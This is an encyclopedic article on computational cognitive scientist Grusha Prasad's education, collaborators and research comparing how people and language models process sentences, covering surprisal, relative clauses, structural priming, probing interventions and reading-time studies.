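# Grusha Prasad: career and research on how people and language models process sentences

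## Education, posts and the basic ideas of the research

Grusha Prasad is a computational cognitive scientist and an assistant professor of computer science at Colgate University in Hamilton, New York. Prasad studies how people and AI systems represent and process sentences. The AI systems are mostly language models, which assign probabilities to words given their context.

Prasad explains on a personal website that the research on human readers turns theories from linguistics and psycholinguistics (the psychology of language) into computational models, derives numerical predictions about behavior from them, and tests those predictions in experiments. Prasad also studies AI systems, using linguistics and psychology to form hypotheses about which properties of a sentence a system encodes and how it uses them when it performs a task.

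### From Hampshire College to Colgate

Prasad studied cognitive science at Hampshire College in Massachusetts from 2013 to 2017, with Joanna Morris as advisor, and managed the college's psycholinguistics lab from 2014. Prasad's main project there, with Morris and Mark Feinstein, was on the singular "they" and was subtitled "How the brain reacts when John decides to treat themselves to sushi". The study looked at the P600, a positive change in voltage at the scalp that peaks about 600 milliseconds after a word and often follows words that break or strain a sentence's grammar. "Themselves" normally refers to a plural, and "John" is one person, so a P600 at "themselves" would suggest that readers find the pairing grammatically difficult. Prasad presented the work at the Psychonomic Society's meeting in November 2017 and at a sentence processing conference in March 2018. Prasad's CV (2026) lists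 the written version, co-authored with Morris, among manuscripts without peer review.

Prasad held two shorter posts that overlapped with the degree. An earlier CV lists a summer internship in 2016 with Giuli Dussias at Penn State's Center for Language Science, and a research assistantship in 2016 and 2017 with Brian Dillon in the linguistics department of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Dillon later became one of Prasad's regular co-authors.

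In 2017 Prasad began a PhD in cognitive science at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, advised by Tal Linzen. Linzen had moved to New York University by 2021, while Prasad remained at Johns Hopkins. The first widely noticed paper from the PhD was *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations in Neural Language Models* (Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen, 2019), which used a technique from human psychology to examine language models. At CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning, it received an honorable mention for the best paper inspired by human language learning and processing.

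In the autumn of 2020, Prasad was a research intern at Facebook AI Research under Adina Williams. They published two papers together the following year, one on human explanations of model behavior and one on new ways to build tests for language models.

The American Psychological Association gave Prasad a Dissertation Research Award in December 2021, and Prasad completed the PhD in June 2022 with a dissertation titled "Towards Characterizing Incremental Structure Building During Sentence Comprehension". "Incremental" means that readers start to work out who did what to whom as the words arrive, so they must settle on a structure, or consider several, before they have all the evidence. In a talk to researchers at the University of Potsdam that same June, Prasad asked which structures people construct as they go.

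In April 2023 Colgate University announced that Prasad had won the Gibson/Fedorenko Young Scholar Prize for a talk on part of the dissertation. The prize honors outstanding talks by young researchers at the Annual Conference on Human Sentence Processing. The talk presented a new parsing model (a program that assigns grammatical structure to a sentence word by word) and a new priming experiment on relative clauses.

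Prasad started at Colgate in July 2022. Prasad's CV dated July 15, 2022 lists the new post, and the one dated March 23, 2026 gives the same rank. Colgate has since published two lists of promotions, both effective July 1, 2026. Neither *Colgate Announces Spring 2026 Faculty Promotions* nor the later list includes Prasad. Eight of the ten assistant professors promoted to associate professor in the two lists joined the university between 2019 and 2021, so Prasad's absence is unsurprising.

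### Collaborators and what they brought

Linzen has been Prasad's most consistent co-author. Linzen directs the Computation and Psycholinguistics Lab, which spans New York University and Johns Hopkins and combines computational models with human experiments. Linzen also helped establish a way of testing language models that treats them somewhat like participants in an experiment. The researcher gives the model a carefully built sentence and looks at the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. If the model gives "writes" a higher probability than "write" after "the boy", it must carry some information about singular and plural, and about which noun is the subject.

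Marten van Schijndel is a computational linguist at Cornell University whose research relates language models to psycholinguistic data such as reading times, according to CNY Corridor's short profile *Marten van Schijndel*. In 2018 van Schijndel and Linzen took trained models and trained them a little further on a small set of sentences that shared one structure, a method they call adaptation. Afterwards, new sentences with the same structure were less surprising to the models, which meant that the models' representations contained some information about the structure. Prasad's 2019 study extended the method from single structures to comparisons between structures.

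Shauli Ravfogel and Yoav Goldberg, both at Bar-Ilan University and the Allen Institute for AI, contributed tools for examining and changing a model's internal representations. A language model represents each word in a sentence as a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues published iterative null space projection, a procedure that finds and removes a chosen property from these vectors. It begins with a probe, a classifier trained to predict a property from the vectors, such as whether a word lies inside a relative clause. A linear probe relies on one direction in the space of possible vectors. The procedure removes each vector's component along that direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats. This produces a set of directions, at right angles to one another, that carry the property. It also leaves vectors from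 which a linear probe can no longer predict the property with high accuracy.

Removing a piece of information from a model shows how the model behaves without it. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) reversed the information instead. They built counterfactual representations, which are vectors altered in one encoded property and otherwise left unchanged. Ravfogel and Prasad contributed equally to the paper, and the sentences for training the probes came from templates that Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen had written two years earlier.

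Prasad's main collaborators on human reading were Dillon and Suhas Arehalli. Arehalli, who like Prasad was a member of Linzen's lab, completed a PhD at Johns Hopkins in 2023 and is now at Macalester College. The University of Minnesota's *Colloquium Featuring Dr. Suhas Arehalli* describes research on how computational models can help explain why some sentences are hard to process during reading. Dillon, Arehalli and Kuan-Jung Huang, a doctoral student of Dillon's, worked with Prasad and Linzen on large studies that compare human reading times with the predictions of language models. Some of these studies track readers' eye movements. Others use self-paced reading, in which each key press reveals the next word and the computer records the time between presses.

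### Language models and surprisal

A language model that reads from left to right takes the first words of a sentence and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The boy threw the ball to the", a good model gives "dog" a fairly high probability and "although" a very low one. BERT, the model family in the 2021 study, instead fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it.

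Surprisal turns these probabilities into a measure of how unexpected a word is. It is the negative logarithm of the word's probability in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. If a model gives "dog" a probability of 1/2 after "The boy threw the ball to the" and gives "girl" a probability of 1/8, then "dog" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "girl" has a surprisal of 3 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, and a word with a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero.

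The logarithm also makes surprisals easy to combine. The probability of a string of words is the product of the probabilities of each word given those before it, so the string's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its words. Two successive words with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 have surprisals of 1 bit and 3 bits, and their joint probability of 1/16 gives a surprisal of 4 bits.

Surprisal connects the two sides of Prasad's research because it can be computed from a model and compared with a person's reading time. Prasad and colleagues, citing John Hale and Roger Levy, note that people process words more easily when the words fit a probable analysis of the sentence. A stronger claim is that surprisal accounts for all of the difficulty of processing a sentence, and garden path sentences are a good way to test it.

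### Relative clauses

A relative clause modifies a noun. In "The books that my cousin likes were interesting", the clause "that my cousin likes" describes the books. The reader has to interpret "the books" both as the subject of "were interesting" and as the object of "likes", though the words appear only once. Linguists say the clause contains a gap, an unpronounced position after "likes" where the object would normally be.

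English has several kinds of relative clause. A subject relative has a gap where its subject would be, and an object relative has a gap where its object would be. A reduced relative omits words such as "that" or "that was". The 2019 and 2021 studies of language models used the same five types, shown here with an underscore for the gap.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Active subject relative | my cousin that _ liked the book |
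| Passive relative, unreduced | the book that _ was liked by my cousin |
| Passive relative, reduced | the book _ liked by my cousin |
| Object relative, unreduced | the book that my cousin liked _ |
| Object relative, reduced | the book my cousin liked _ |

No single word marks all five phrases, and the order of their nouns and verbs varies. They all share the gap, which is invisible in the text. A system that treats them as the same kind of phrase has therefore learned something more abstract than a particular word or word order. This makes relative clauses useful for studying what a language model has learned about grammar.

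### Garden path sentences

The opening of a garden path sentence suggests a reading that a later word rules out. The standard English example is "The horse raced past the barn fell". Most readers take "raced" as the main verb and then cannot fit "fell" into the sentence. The sentence is grammatical because "raced past the barn" can be a reduced passive relative clause describing a horse that someone raced past the barn. The full form, "The horse that was raced past the barn fell", does not cause this difficulty.

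An example with invented numbers shows how surprisal would explain the difficulty. Suppose that by the end of "barn" the reader gives the relative clause reading a probability of 1/100. Suppose also that "fell" can follow only on that reading, where it has a probability of 1/10. The probability of "fell" is then 1/1000, a surprisal of about 10 bits. In the version with "that was", the relative clause reading is certain, so "fell" has a probability of 1/10 and a surprisal of about 3.3 bits. The difference of about 6.6 bits is the surprisal of the relative clause reading in the ambiguous version. If each bit adds a fixed number of milliseconds to reading time, the theory predicts how much longer people should spend on "fell" in the ambiguous version.

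Older accounts explain reading difficulty differently. In psycholinguist Lyn Frazier's Garden Path Theory, as the encyclopedia OECS summarizes it, readers form a single analysis as quickly as possible, favoring simpler structures and more local attachments. When that analysis fails, they have to build another. On this view, a reader could find two words equally improbable but slow down much more at the one that forces a new analysis. A pure surprisal account predicts equal slowing, and this disagreement motivated the large reading studies.

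### Structural priming

Structural priming, also called syntactic priming, is the tendency to expect or reuse a recently encountered sentence structure. English speakers can describe a transfer in two ways, as in "The boy threw the ball to the dog" and "The boy threw the dog the ball". Someone who has just read or heard the first sentence is more likely to expect "The lawyer sent the letter to the client" than "The lawyer sent the client the letter".

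The boy and the ball are unrelated to the lawyer and the letter, and the two sentences about the lawyer differ only in structure. So if the first sentence about the boy raises expectations for one lawyer sentence more than for the other, the mind must represent something about the structure itself. Psycholinguists use this inference to find out which sentences people represent alike. The effect can also accumulate, so that a structure becomes easier to process after many examples.

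Researchers can use adaptation to make the same inference about language models. They train a model further on a few sentences, which corresponds to a reader's recent experience. A fall in the model's surprisal corresponds to the reader's raised expectation. The parallel is in the logic of the experiment. Adaptation changes a model's internal settings through training, and a similar result in people and models would not by itself show that the same mechanism produced it.

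### Agreement attractors

In English, a present-tense verb agrees with its subject in number, even when other words separate them. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" agrees with "the skater", but the plural noun "officers" comes between them. "Officers" is called an agreement attractor because it differs from the subject in number and can lead a speaker or a model to use "are" by mistake.

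To choose the correct verb form for the right reason, a system has to identify where the relative clause ends. "Love" is inside the clause and agrees with "officers", while "is" is outside it and agrees with "skater". "The skater that the officer loves is happy" is a much weaker test, because both nouns are singular and a model could produce "is" without finding the boundary.

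## Testing what language models know about syntax, 2019 to 2021

Much of Prasad's PhD research looked for the information inside language models that lets them choose the right verb form in complicated sentences. The models in the 2019 and 2021 studies are small and old by current standards, but researchers still use structural priming and altered vectors to study newer ones.

### The 2019 priming study

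In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (2019), Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen studied 75 LSTM language models. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sentence one word at a time and updates an internal state as it goes. The 75 models covered every combination of five network sizes, three amounts of training text (2, 10 or 20 million words) and five separate samples of Wikipedia. With so many models, a result was unlikely to be peculiar to one network.

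The test sentences had seven structures. Five were the types of relative clause in the table above, as in "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the beautiful country". The other two joined a pair of verbs with "and", as in "The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the beautiful country". These coordinated sentences used almost the same words as the relative clause sentences but had no gap. The researchers generated all the sentences from templates and added adjectives and adverbs at random. Without this variation, a model could have adapted to a superficial pattern, such as "that" always being the third word.

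For each pair of structures, X and Y, the procedure had four steps:

1. Compute the model's average surprisal on 50 sentences with structure Y.
2. Train the model a little further on 20 sentences with structure X. These share no nouns or verbs with the 50 test sentences.
3. Compute the average surprisal on the same 50 sentences again.
4. Subtract the new average from the old one.

A large drop suggests that the model represents X and Y alike. However, structures with a high surprisal at the start tended to show larger drops whatever the model had trained on. The researchers therefore fitted a straight line that predicted the drop from the initial surprisal. Its slope was 0.061, so a structure that started one unit above the average would show an extra drop of about 0.06 for this reason alone. They subtracted that part and called the rest the adaptation effect:

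adaptation effect = drop − 0.061 × (initial surprisal of Y − average initial surprisal)

Each of the seven structures primed itself more than it primed the others. The two kinds of coordinated sentence also primed each other more than they primed relative clauses, even though many sentences of one kind were implausible. Relative clauses of different types primed each other more than they primed coordinated sentences, but only by about 0.08 units of surprisal, compared with about 0.35 for the coordinated sentences.

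Among relative clauses, two types primed each other more when both or neither were passive, and when both or neither were reduced. Passivity mattered slightly more, so the models treated "the conspiracy the employee welcomed" as closer to "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed" than to "the conspiracy welcomed by the employee", as a linguist would.

The most important limit on what the grouping shows came from a comparison with networks that had no training before the 20 adaptation sentences. Any grouping in these untrained networks had to come from words that the adaptation and test sentences shared, such as "that" and "by". The trained models grouped clauses of the same type, and clauses that matched in reduction, more strongly than the untrained ones did. For the class of all relative clauses, trained and untrained models did not differ. Prasad and colleagues suggested that the word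 "and" was responsible, because every coordinated sentence contained it and no relative clause sentence did. A network could separate the two classes by that word alone, so the study did not establish that LSTMs represent the gap that all relative clauses share.

The grouping was also weaker in models trained on 20 million words than in models trained on 2 million. The researchers concluded that more text of the same kind was unlikely to produce more abstract representations in these models.

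Finally, the researchers found no significant relationship between the grouping and how well a model handled agreement. LSTMs were close to chance on sentences such as "The farmer that the parents love swims", where an object relative clause separates the subject from its verb. Object relatives are rare, so a model that represented them like other relative clauses might be expected to do better by applying what it had learned from more common types. But either the similarity was too weak to help, or the models did not use it when predicting verbs.

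### Kodner and Gupta's objection

The comparison with untrained networks had already shown that shared words could imitate a syntactic effect. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, then ran the 2019 test on two baselines that had no access to the syntax of the adaptation sentences. One was a set of n-gram models, which predict a word from at most the three words before it. The other used the original trained LSTMs but scrambled the words of each adaptation sentence, which kept the vocabulary but destroyed the structure.

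Both baselines passed the main test. The n-gram models showed a larger effect for the same structure than for different structures in six of the seven cases, and so did the LSTMs with scrambled sentences. Both also showed the grouping by passivity and reduction. Kodner and Gupta concluded that the test could not distinguish a model that represents syntax from one that relies on word order and vocabulary. They partly blamed the templates. Only some nouns can plausibly "welcome" something, for example, so sentences from one template tend to contain words that are used in similar ways in other sentences.

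Both baselines showed smaller effects than the original study, and neither reproduced the whole pattern. The n-gram models separated the two classes only after adapting to coordinated sentences, and the LSTMs with scrambled input did so only after adapting to relative clauses. Kodner and Gupta proposed that an ordinary LSTM shows larger effects because it combines both sources of information, but they did not test the combination directly. Their more basic criticism was that the 2019 study had set no threshold for a meaningful effect, so a smaller effect would have led to the same conclusion.

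Bhattacharya and van Schijndel replied directly in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize* (2020). They argued that the difference in size matters and that the priming method is sound if researchers use reasonable baselines. They used shuffled sentences as a baseline to study filler-gap constructions, a family that includes relative clauses and questions such as "What does Leslie like?". In these constructions, an early word or phrase, the filler, belongs in a gap later in the sentence.

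Bhattacharya and van Schijndel found that, in five LSTMs, sentences with an apparent filler and gap primed one another more than shuffled sentences did. They took this as evidence that the models represent the existence of a filler-gap dependency. They found no evidence that the models share a representation of the rules that make some of these sentences ungrammatical. Shuffling controls for vocabulary, but it also removes word order, so local word sequences could still account for some of the extra priming.

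### AlterRep

Priming compares different sentences, so it is hard to exclude every difference in their words. AlterRep, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this problem by keeping the sentence the same and changing the model's internal vector for one word. If the model's prediction then changes as expected from the grammar, the altered information must have affected it.

The researchers applied AlterRep to BERT and hid the verb "is" in sentences such as "The skater that the officers love is happy". If BERT treated the hidden verb as part of the relative clause, the verb should agree with the attractor "officers", so the probability of "are" should rise.

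The method starts with iterative null space projection, the repeated probing and removal described earlier. The probes learned to separate words inside a relative clause from words outside one. The training examples included the same word in both roles. "Book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All the verbs were in past-tense forms that are the same for singular and plural subjects, so that the probes would not accidentally learn grammatical number. The procedure produced eight directions in BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 dimensions.

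The researchers then split the hidden verb's vector into its components along the eight directions and a remainder. A positive component means "inside" and a negative one means "outside". To make an "inside" version of the vector, they gave every component a positive sign, multiplied it by a scale factor and added the remainder back unchanged. The "outside" version has negative signs instead. If w₁ to w₈ are the directions, each of length 1, and c₁ to c₈ are the components, then:

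inside version = remainder + α × (|c₁|w₁ + … + |c₈|w₈)

outside version = remainder − α × (|c₁|w₁ + … + |c₈|w₈)

The scale factor α was 4 in the main experiments. Suppose there were only one direction and the verb's component along it were −0.5, which correctly means "outside". The inside version flips the sign and multiplies by 4, which gives +2. The outside version keeps the sign and gives −2, which strengthens information that was already correct. The researchers replaced the old vector with the new one at a single layer, ran BERT's remaining layers as usual and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". They measured error as the wrong form's share of their combined probability.

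In BERT-base, which has 12 layers, the inside version raised the error in the middle layers, by up to 14 percentage points in layer 7. The outside version lowered it by at most 2 points, in layer 6, and the error bars overlapped with the original result. The average error was only 8% before any change, which left little room for improvement. On sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, the outside version lowered the error by up to 16 points, again in layer 6.

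Several controls support the interpretation that these directions carry information about clause boundaries:

- The changes had no significant effect on sentences without a relative clause or sentences whose two nouns had the same number. Grammar predicts this, since the boundary makes no difference to the verb there.
- Changes along ten sets of random directions had very small effects in BERT-base, and these did not follow the predicted pattern.
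- Directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, though less strongly. This suggests that BERT's representation of clause boundaries is partly shared across types and partly specific to each.

The transfer across types is better evidence for an abstract category than the 2019 grouping was, because the words of the test sentence stayed the same. But it comes from a different kind of model, so it does not settle what the LSTMs had learned. The middle layers of BERT-large gave similar results. Random directions had larger effects in the smaller versions of BERT, and no layer of the smallest version, which has two, showed the predicted pattern.

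A probe could detect whether a word was inside a relative clause with more than 90% accuracy in every layer that combines information from the surrounding words, but changing that information affected the verb as grammar predicts only in the middle layers. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it.

An important limitation of AlterRep is that it finds and changes information along straight lines, while BERT's layers transform vectors in non-linear ways. A later layer could hide the effect of altering a vector. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advised more caution about negative results than positive ones. The evidence that the middle layers use clause boundaries is stronger than the evidence that the early and late layers do not.

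### Human explanations of model behavior

During an internship at Facebook AI Research, Prasad worked on *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020). The study examined whether the words that people think influence a model's decisions actually do. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

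The examples came from Adversarial NLI, a dataset whose contributors tried to write statements that would fool a model. Those who succeeded explained why the right answer was correct and why they thought the model had failed. The researchers compared these explanations with integrated gradients, a method that gives each input word a score for how much it pushed the model toward or away from the right answer.

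The researchers used three methods to turn an explanation into scores for individual words. The simplest was to mark the input words that also appeared in the explanation, apart from very common words. For the second, they trained another model that received the explanation along with the input. For the third, three of the researchers took a random set of 60 examples and marked the words they believed the writer had considered important. The alignment score was the correlation between these scores and the model's, minus the correlation obtained with an explanation of a different example. A score of zero means that the right explanation matched no better than a random one.

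The table gives each model's accuracy and its alignment on the 60 examples. The first six models are transformers, the same type of network as BERT.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Alignment, shared words | Alignment, expert marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 48.0 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| RoBERTa-base | 50.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| ELECTRA-base | 52.3 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| BERT-large | 49.2 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.4 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
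| ELECTRA-large | 58.1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| LSTM-based model | 40.0 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 35.8 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

BERT-base had the highest alignment on all three measures, and the smaller version of each transformer scored higher than the larger one. Accuracy did not predict alignment well. The two had a correlation of 0.42 under expert marking, but this fell to −0.04 without the bag-of-words model, which did badly on both.

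The two automatic methods agreed only weakly with the expert marking (correlations of 0.24 and 0.14). The dataset also had explanations only for wrong answers, and each explanation mixed reasons for the right answer with guesses about the model's mistake. Despite these limits, the result supports the study's modest conclusion that accuracy alone does not show whether a model makes decisions the way people expect.

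Prasad also co-authored the 2021 paper on Dynabench, a platform where people write new test examples meant to fool current models, so that the tests can change as models improve.

### Later tests on larger models

Researchers can now prime a model without further training by putting the prime in its input, directly before the test sentence. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) did this in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* with models of up to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used pairs such as "The girl gave the boy the ball" and "The girl gave the ball to the boy".

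When the prime and the test sentence shared no words, both structures showed priming for only 26 to 38% of the items. Repeated words made priming stronger and more balanced. Even repeating a preposition increased priming a lot, whereas priming in people does not depend on repeated function words. These results support Kodner and Gupta's concern that vocabulary accounts for much of what looks like syntax.

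Priming also appears in the text models write. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) gave seven open models a prime followed by the start of a new sentence, such as "The student sent the". All seven completed it with the prime's structure more often than they did after no prime, an unrelated structure or the alternative structure. This held even when the prime and the new sentence shared no words. Completions that repeated the structure also repeated more of the prime's words, so the study does not completely separate structural from lexical repetition.

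*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared replies from sixteen models with human replies to the same messages, using messages from other conversations as a control. The models' replies had more syntactic overlap with the message than the human replies did, but not more conditional reuse, which is reuse that depends on the particular message.

Newer causal experiments support the idea that models share grammatical information across constructions. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on seven constructions, including questions and relative clauses. They copied the component along one direction from a word's vector in a sentence with a gap into the matching vector in a sentence without a gap. They trained this direction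 to change the model's prediction, whereas AlterRep looks for directions that classify words well.

Directions learned from some constructions also worked on others, much better than on control tasks such as subject-verb agreement. Relative clauses were more isolated than most other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that relative clauses are common enough for models to develop a separate way of processing them, and too different from the rarer constructions to help with those. The experiment included only relative clauses with an object gap, so it did not retest whether the five types from 2019 belong together.

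*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) combines priming and intervention most directly. It used garden path sentences as primes in 24 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", "the deer" first looks like the object of "hunted". After reading such a sentence, the models were more likely to treat "the baby" as an object in a new sentence beginning "While the nurse washed the baby". The effect was about three quarters as large as that of a sentence in which the noun really was an object.

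Ding also checked whether the word sequence "hunted the deer" could produce this effect without the mistaken reading. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the same sequence, but "the deer" cannot be the object of "hunted". The median effect was only 12% as large, which suggests that word sequences explain little of the priming in most models. But in the largest model it was 45% as large, so the problem Kodner and Gupta raised has not disappeared as models have grown.

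To find where the models kept the abandoned reading, Ding replaced the vectors for "the deer" with vectors from a version of the sentence with a comma after "hunted", which rules out the mistaken reading. This removed most of the effect on average, and almost all of it in the two largest models tested. A linear probe could also tell object nouns from subject nouns with 96 to 99% accuracy in all seven models where Ding tried it. But in only three of the seven, moving the vectors along the probe's direction reduced the effect more than moving them along random directions. Ding concluded that the information is spread over more than one direction. The difference AlterRep found in BERT between what a probe can detect and what an intervention can change therefore also appears in much larger models.

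## Comparing language models with human readers, 2019 to 2026

Priming studies of language models are modeled on priming in people, whose expectations also shift with recent experience. But psychologists disagreed about how quickly readers' expectations change and whether self-paced reading can measure the change. Prasad and Linzen addressed this dispute in an experiment with more than 600 readers. Reading times from the same project then provided evidence on whether surprisal explains why garden path sentences are hard.

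### How quickly readers adapt to rare structures

Fine, Jaeger and colleagues (2013), in *Rapid Expectation Adaptation during Syntactic Comprehension*, proposed that readers adjust their expectations to what they are reading. Their test sentences included "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid". Like "The horse raced past the barn fell", it contains a reduced relative clause, which most readers recognize only at "conducted". In ordinary English, the verbs in their first experiment introduce a relative clause less than 1% of the time, which gives the structure a surprisal of about 7 bits. In the experiment, half of the ambiguous sentences had one, which corresponds to a surprisal of 1 bit. Readers who learned this should have less and less trouble with "conducted".

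The garden path effect is the extra time readers spend on the disambiguating words compared with an unambiguous version of the sentence. As predicted, it shrank steadily, and by the end it was not significantly larger than in sentences where the usual reading was correct.

But people also get faster at the self-paced reading task itself, and this can look like learning the syntax. Suppose a reader starts at 400 milliseconds per word on easy sentences and 500 on hard ones, and practice cuts both times by a fifth. The times fall to 320 and 400, so the gap shrinks from 100 to 80 although the reader has learned nothing about relative clauses. Prasad and Linzen call this speedup "task adaptation" and distinguish it from "syntactic adaptation", a change in the reader's expectations about sentence structure.

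Fine and colleagues tried to separate syntactic adaptation from practice in a second experiment. One group of 40 people first read 16 sentences with relative clauses, and another 40 read 16 unrelated sentences, so both had the same amount of practice. Both groups then read more relative clauses. The first group showed a smaller garden path effect, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In 2018 Stack and colleagues ran a larger version with 423 participants and found no significant difference between the groups. They concluded that practice probably explained the original result. Jaeger and colleagues replied in 2019 with a reanalysis and simulations, arguing that Stack's data supported syntactic adaptation.

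Prasad and Linzen answered with new experiments in *Rapid Syntactic Adaptation in Self-Paced Reading* (2021). They recruited 80 people to repeat a simpler study by Fine and Jaeger, and again found that the garden path effect shrank. They then checked whether practice helps more with slow sentences. To avoid circular reasoning, they used half of the participants to sort sentences by difficulty and the other half to measure the speedup, and averaged the results across 1,000 random splits. People sped up most on sentences they had read slowly at first, even if those sentences contained no relative clause. Practice alone could therefore produce at least part of the shrinkage.

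The analysis included 642 of the 828 people recruited for the main experiment. The rest were excluded mainly for answering too many comprehension questions incorrectly. One group first read 16 sentences with reduced relative clauses and 16 fillers (ordinary sentences without the structure under study), while the other read 32 fillers. Both groups then read the same mixture of 12 sentences with reduced relative clauses, 12 with unreduced ones and 24 fillers.

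The garden path effect was 14.07 milliseconds in the group that had read only fillers and 5.67 milliseconds in the group that had read reduced relative clauses. The difference of 8.4 milliseconds was significant (p = 0.001), so readers had learned something beyond how to do the task. But it was small compared with the effect of practice, which sped up the reading of filler sentences by 74 milliseconds per word in a separate comparison within the second group.

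In that comparison, reduced relative clauses that started at a similar speed to the fillers sped up by only 57 milliseconds. If syntactic learning added to the benefit of practice, they should have sped up more than the fillers. Prasad and Linzen acknowledged that this is a problem for the assumption that the two kinds of adaptation are independent. The 8.4 milliseconds are therefore good evidence that exposure to the structure matters, but a less certain measure of how much it matters.

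Prasad and Linzen also estimated statistical power, the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. If the true effect is as large as the one they found, repeating their experiment with 80% power would take between 400 and 800 participants. If the effect is at the low end of the range consistent with their data, even 800 may be too few. Studies of what strengthens or weakens adaptation would need more people. If the effect in those studies were half as large, 1,200 participants would give a power of only 60%. Given these estimates, it is not surprising that experiments with 80 and 423 people had mixed results.

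The study did not establish what the readers had learned. They may have come to expect reduced relative clauses, but they may also have noticed that a verb always appeared at the same position, or that many sentences were ambiguous. Kodner and Gupta had raised a similar problem for the priming of language models.

### The claim that surprisal is enough

Surprisal theory, which Hale and Levy developed, proposes that readers keep all the possible analyses of a sentence in mind and give each a probability. A word is hard to the extent that it forces them to revise those probabilities, and the size of the revision equals the word's surprisal. The theory seeks to explain garden path sentences with this single mechanism, which already helps to explain reading times in ordinary text, whereas two-stage theories, such as Frazier's, need a second mechanism for rebuilding a failed analysis.

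Supporters of surprisal theory had shown that disambiguating words have higher surprisal in garden path sentences. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, argued that this is not enough, because the theory also predicts the size of the slowdown. Earlier research had found that each bit of surprisal adds about 4 milliseconds in self-paced reading. Another study had found a garden path effect of 70 milliseconds in sentences like "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset". To explain that effect, the surprisal of "was" would have to be 70/4 = 17.5 bits higher than in the version with a comma after "phoned", which would make the word 2^17.5, or about 185,000, times less probable.

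Van Schijndel and Linzen tested the prediction with two LSTM language models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on soap opera dialogue. They included the second because Wikipedia's complicated sentences might have led the first to assign too high a probability to rare structures. Prasad was not an author, but all the human reading times came from experiments by Prasad and Linzen. The first two rows of the table below come from a 2019 experiment with 224 people. The third comes from the 73 people whose data Prasad and Linzen kept in the first experiment of the adaptation study.

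| Ambiguity | Example | Average garden path effect |
|---|---|---|
| Object/clause | The employees understood the contract would be changed | 15 ms |
| Transitive/intransitive | Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset | 28 ms |
| Main verb/reduced relative | The evil genie served the golden figs went into a trance | 22 ms |

In the filler sentences, each bit of surprisal slowed these readers by about 2 milliseconds in total, spread over the following words. Van Schijndel and Linzen multiplied the models' surprisals by this rate to predict the garden path effects. The predictions were in the right direction but much too small for all three ambiguities. They were also slightly larger for object/clause sentences than for transitive/intransitive ones, the reverse of the human pattern. A higher rate per bit could not correct this order, because it would enlarge every prediction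 by the same proportion.

Two checks ruled out simple failures of the models. The models often assigned surprisals above 18 bits, so they could give a word a very low probability. Just before the disambiguating word, the Wikipedia model also predicted continuations that fit the mistaken reading, as people do. However, different people had read each construction, and there were too few readers to rank the constructions reliably.

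### The Syntactic Ambiguity Processing Benchmark

Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), a group that included Prasad, Dillon and Linzen, built a much larger dataset for *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*. It contains self-paced reading times from 2,000 people, each of whom read examples of all seven constructions. Each person saw only four sentences per condition, to limit the adaptation that Prasad and Linzen had studied, along with 40 fillers from news articles, magazines and fiction. At least 220 people read each test sentence, enough to study sentences individually.

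The researchers used two language models: the Wikipedia LSTM from the 2021 study and the smallest version of GPT-2, a transformer. They fitted a function to the filler sentences that related reading time to surprisal while also accounting for word length, frequency and position. Because difficulty often shows up a little late in self-paced reading, the function included the surprisal of the current word and the three words before it. For GPT-2, the surprisal part was:

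1.12 × s(n) + 1.12 × s(n−1) + 0.58 × s(n−2) + 0.24 × s(n−3)

Here s(n) is the surprisal of the current word in bits, and the result is in milliseconds. If a word's surprisal rises by 10 bits, the function predicts about 11 milliseconds of extra reading time on that word, 11 on the next, 6 on the third and 2 on the fourth. If surprisal explains all the difficulty, the same function should also predict reading times for garden path sentences.

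Two language models greatly underestimated how much people slow down when reading one type of ambiguous sentence. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", the reader learns at "remained" that someone fed the lamb to the girl. In sentences of this type, people spent 202.1 milliseconds longer on the word after the disambiguating one than they did in the unambiguous version with "who was fed". The LSTM predicted a slowdown of 6.6 milliseconds and GPT-2 predicted 7.1, so the observed slowdown was roughly 30 times as large.

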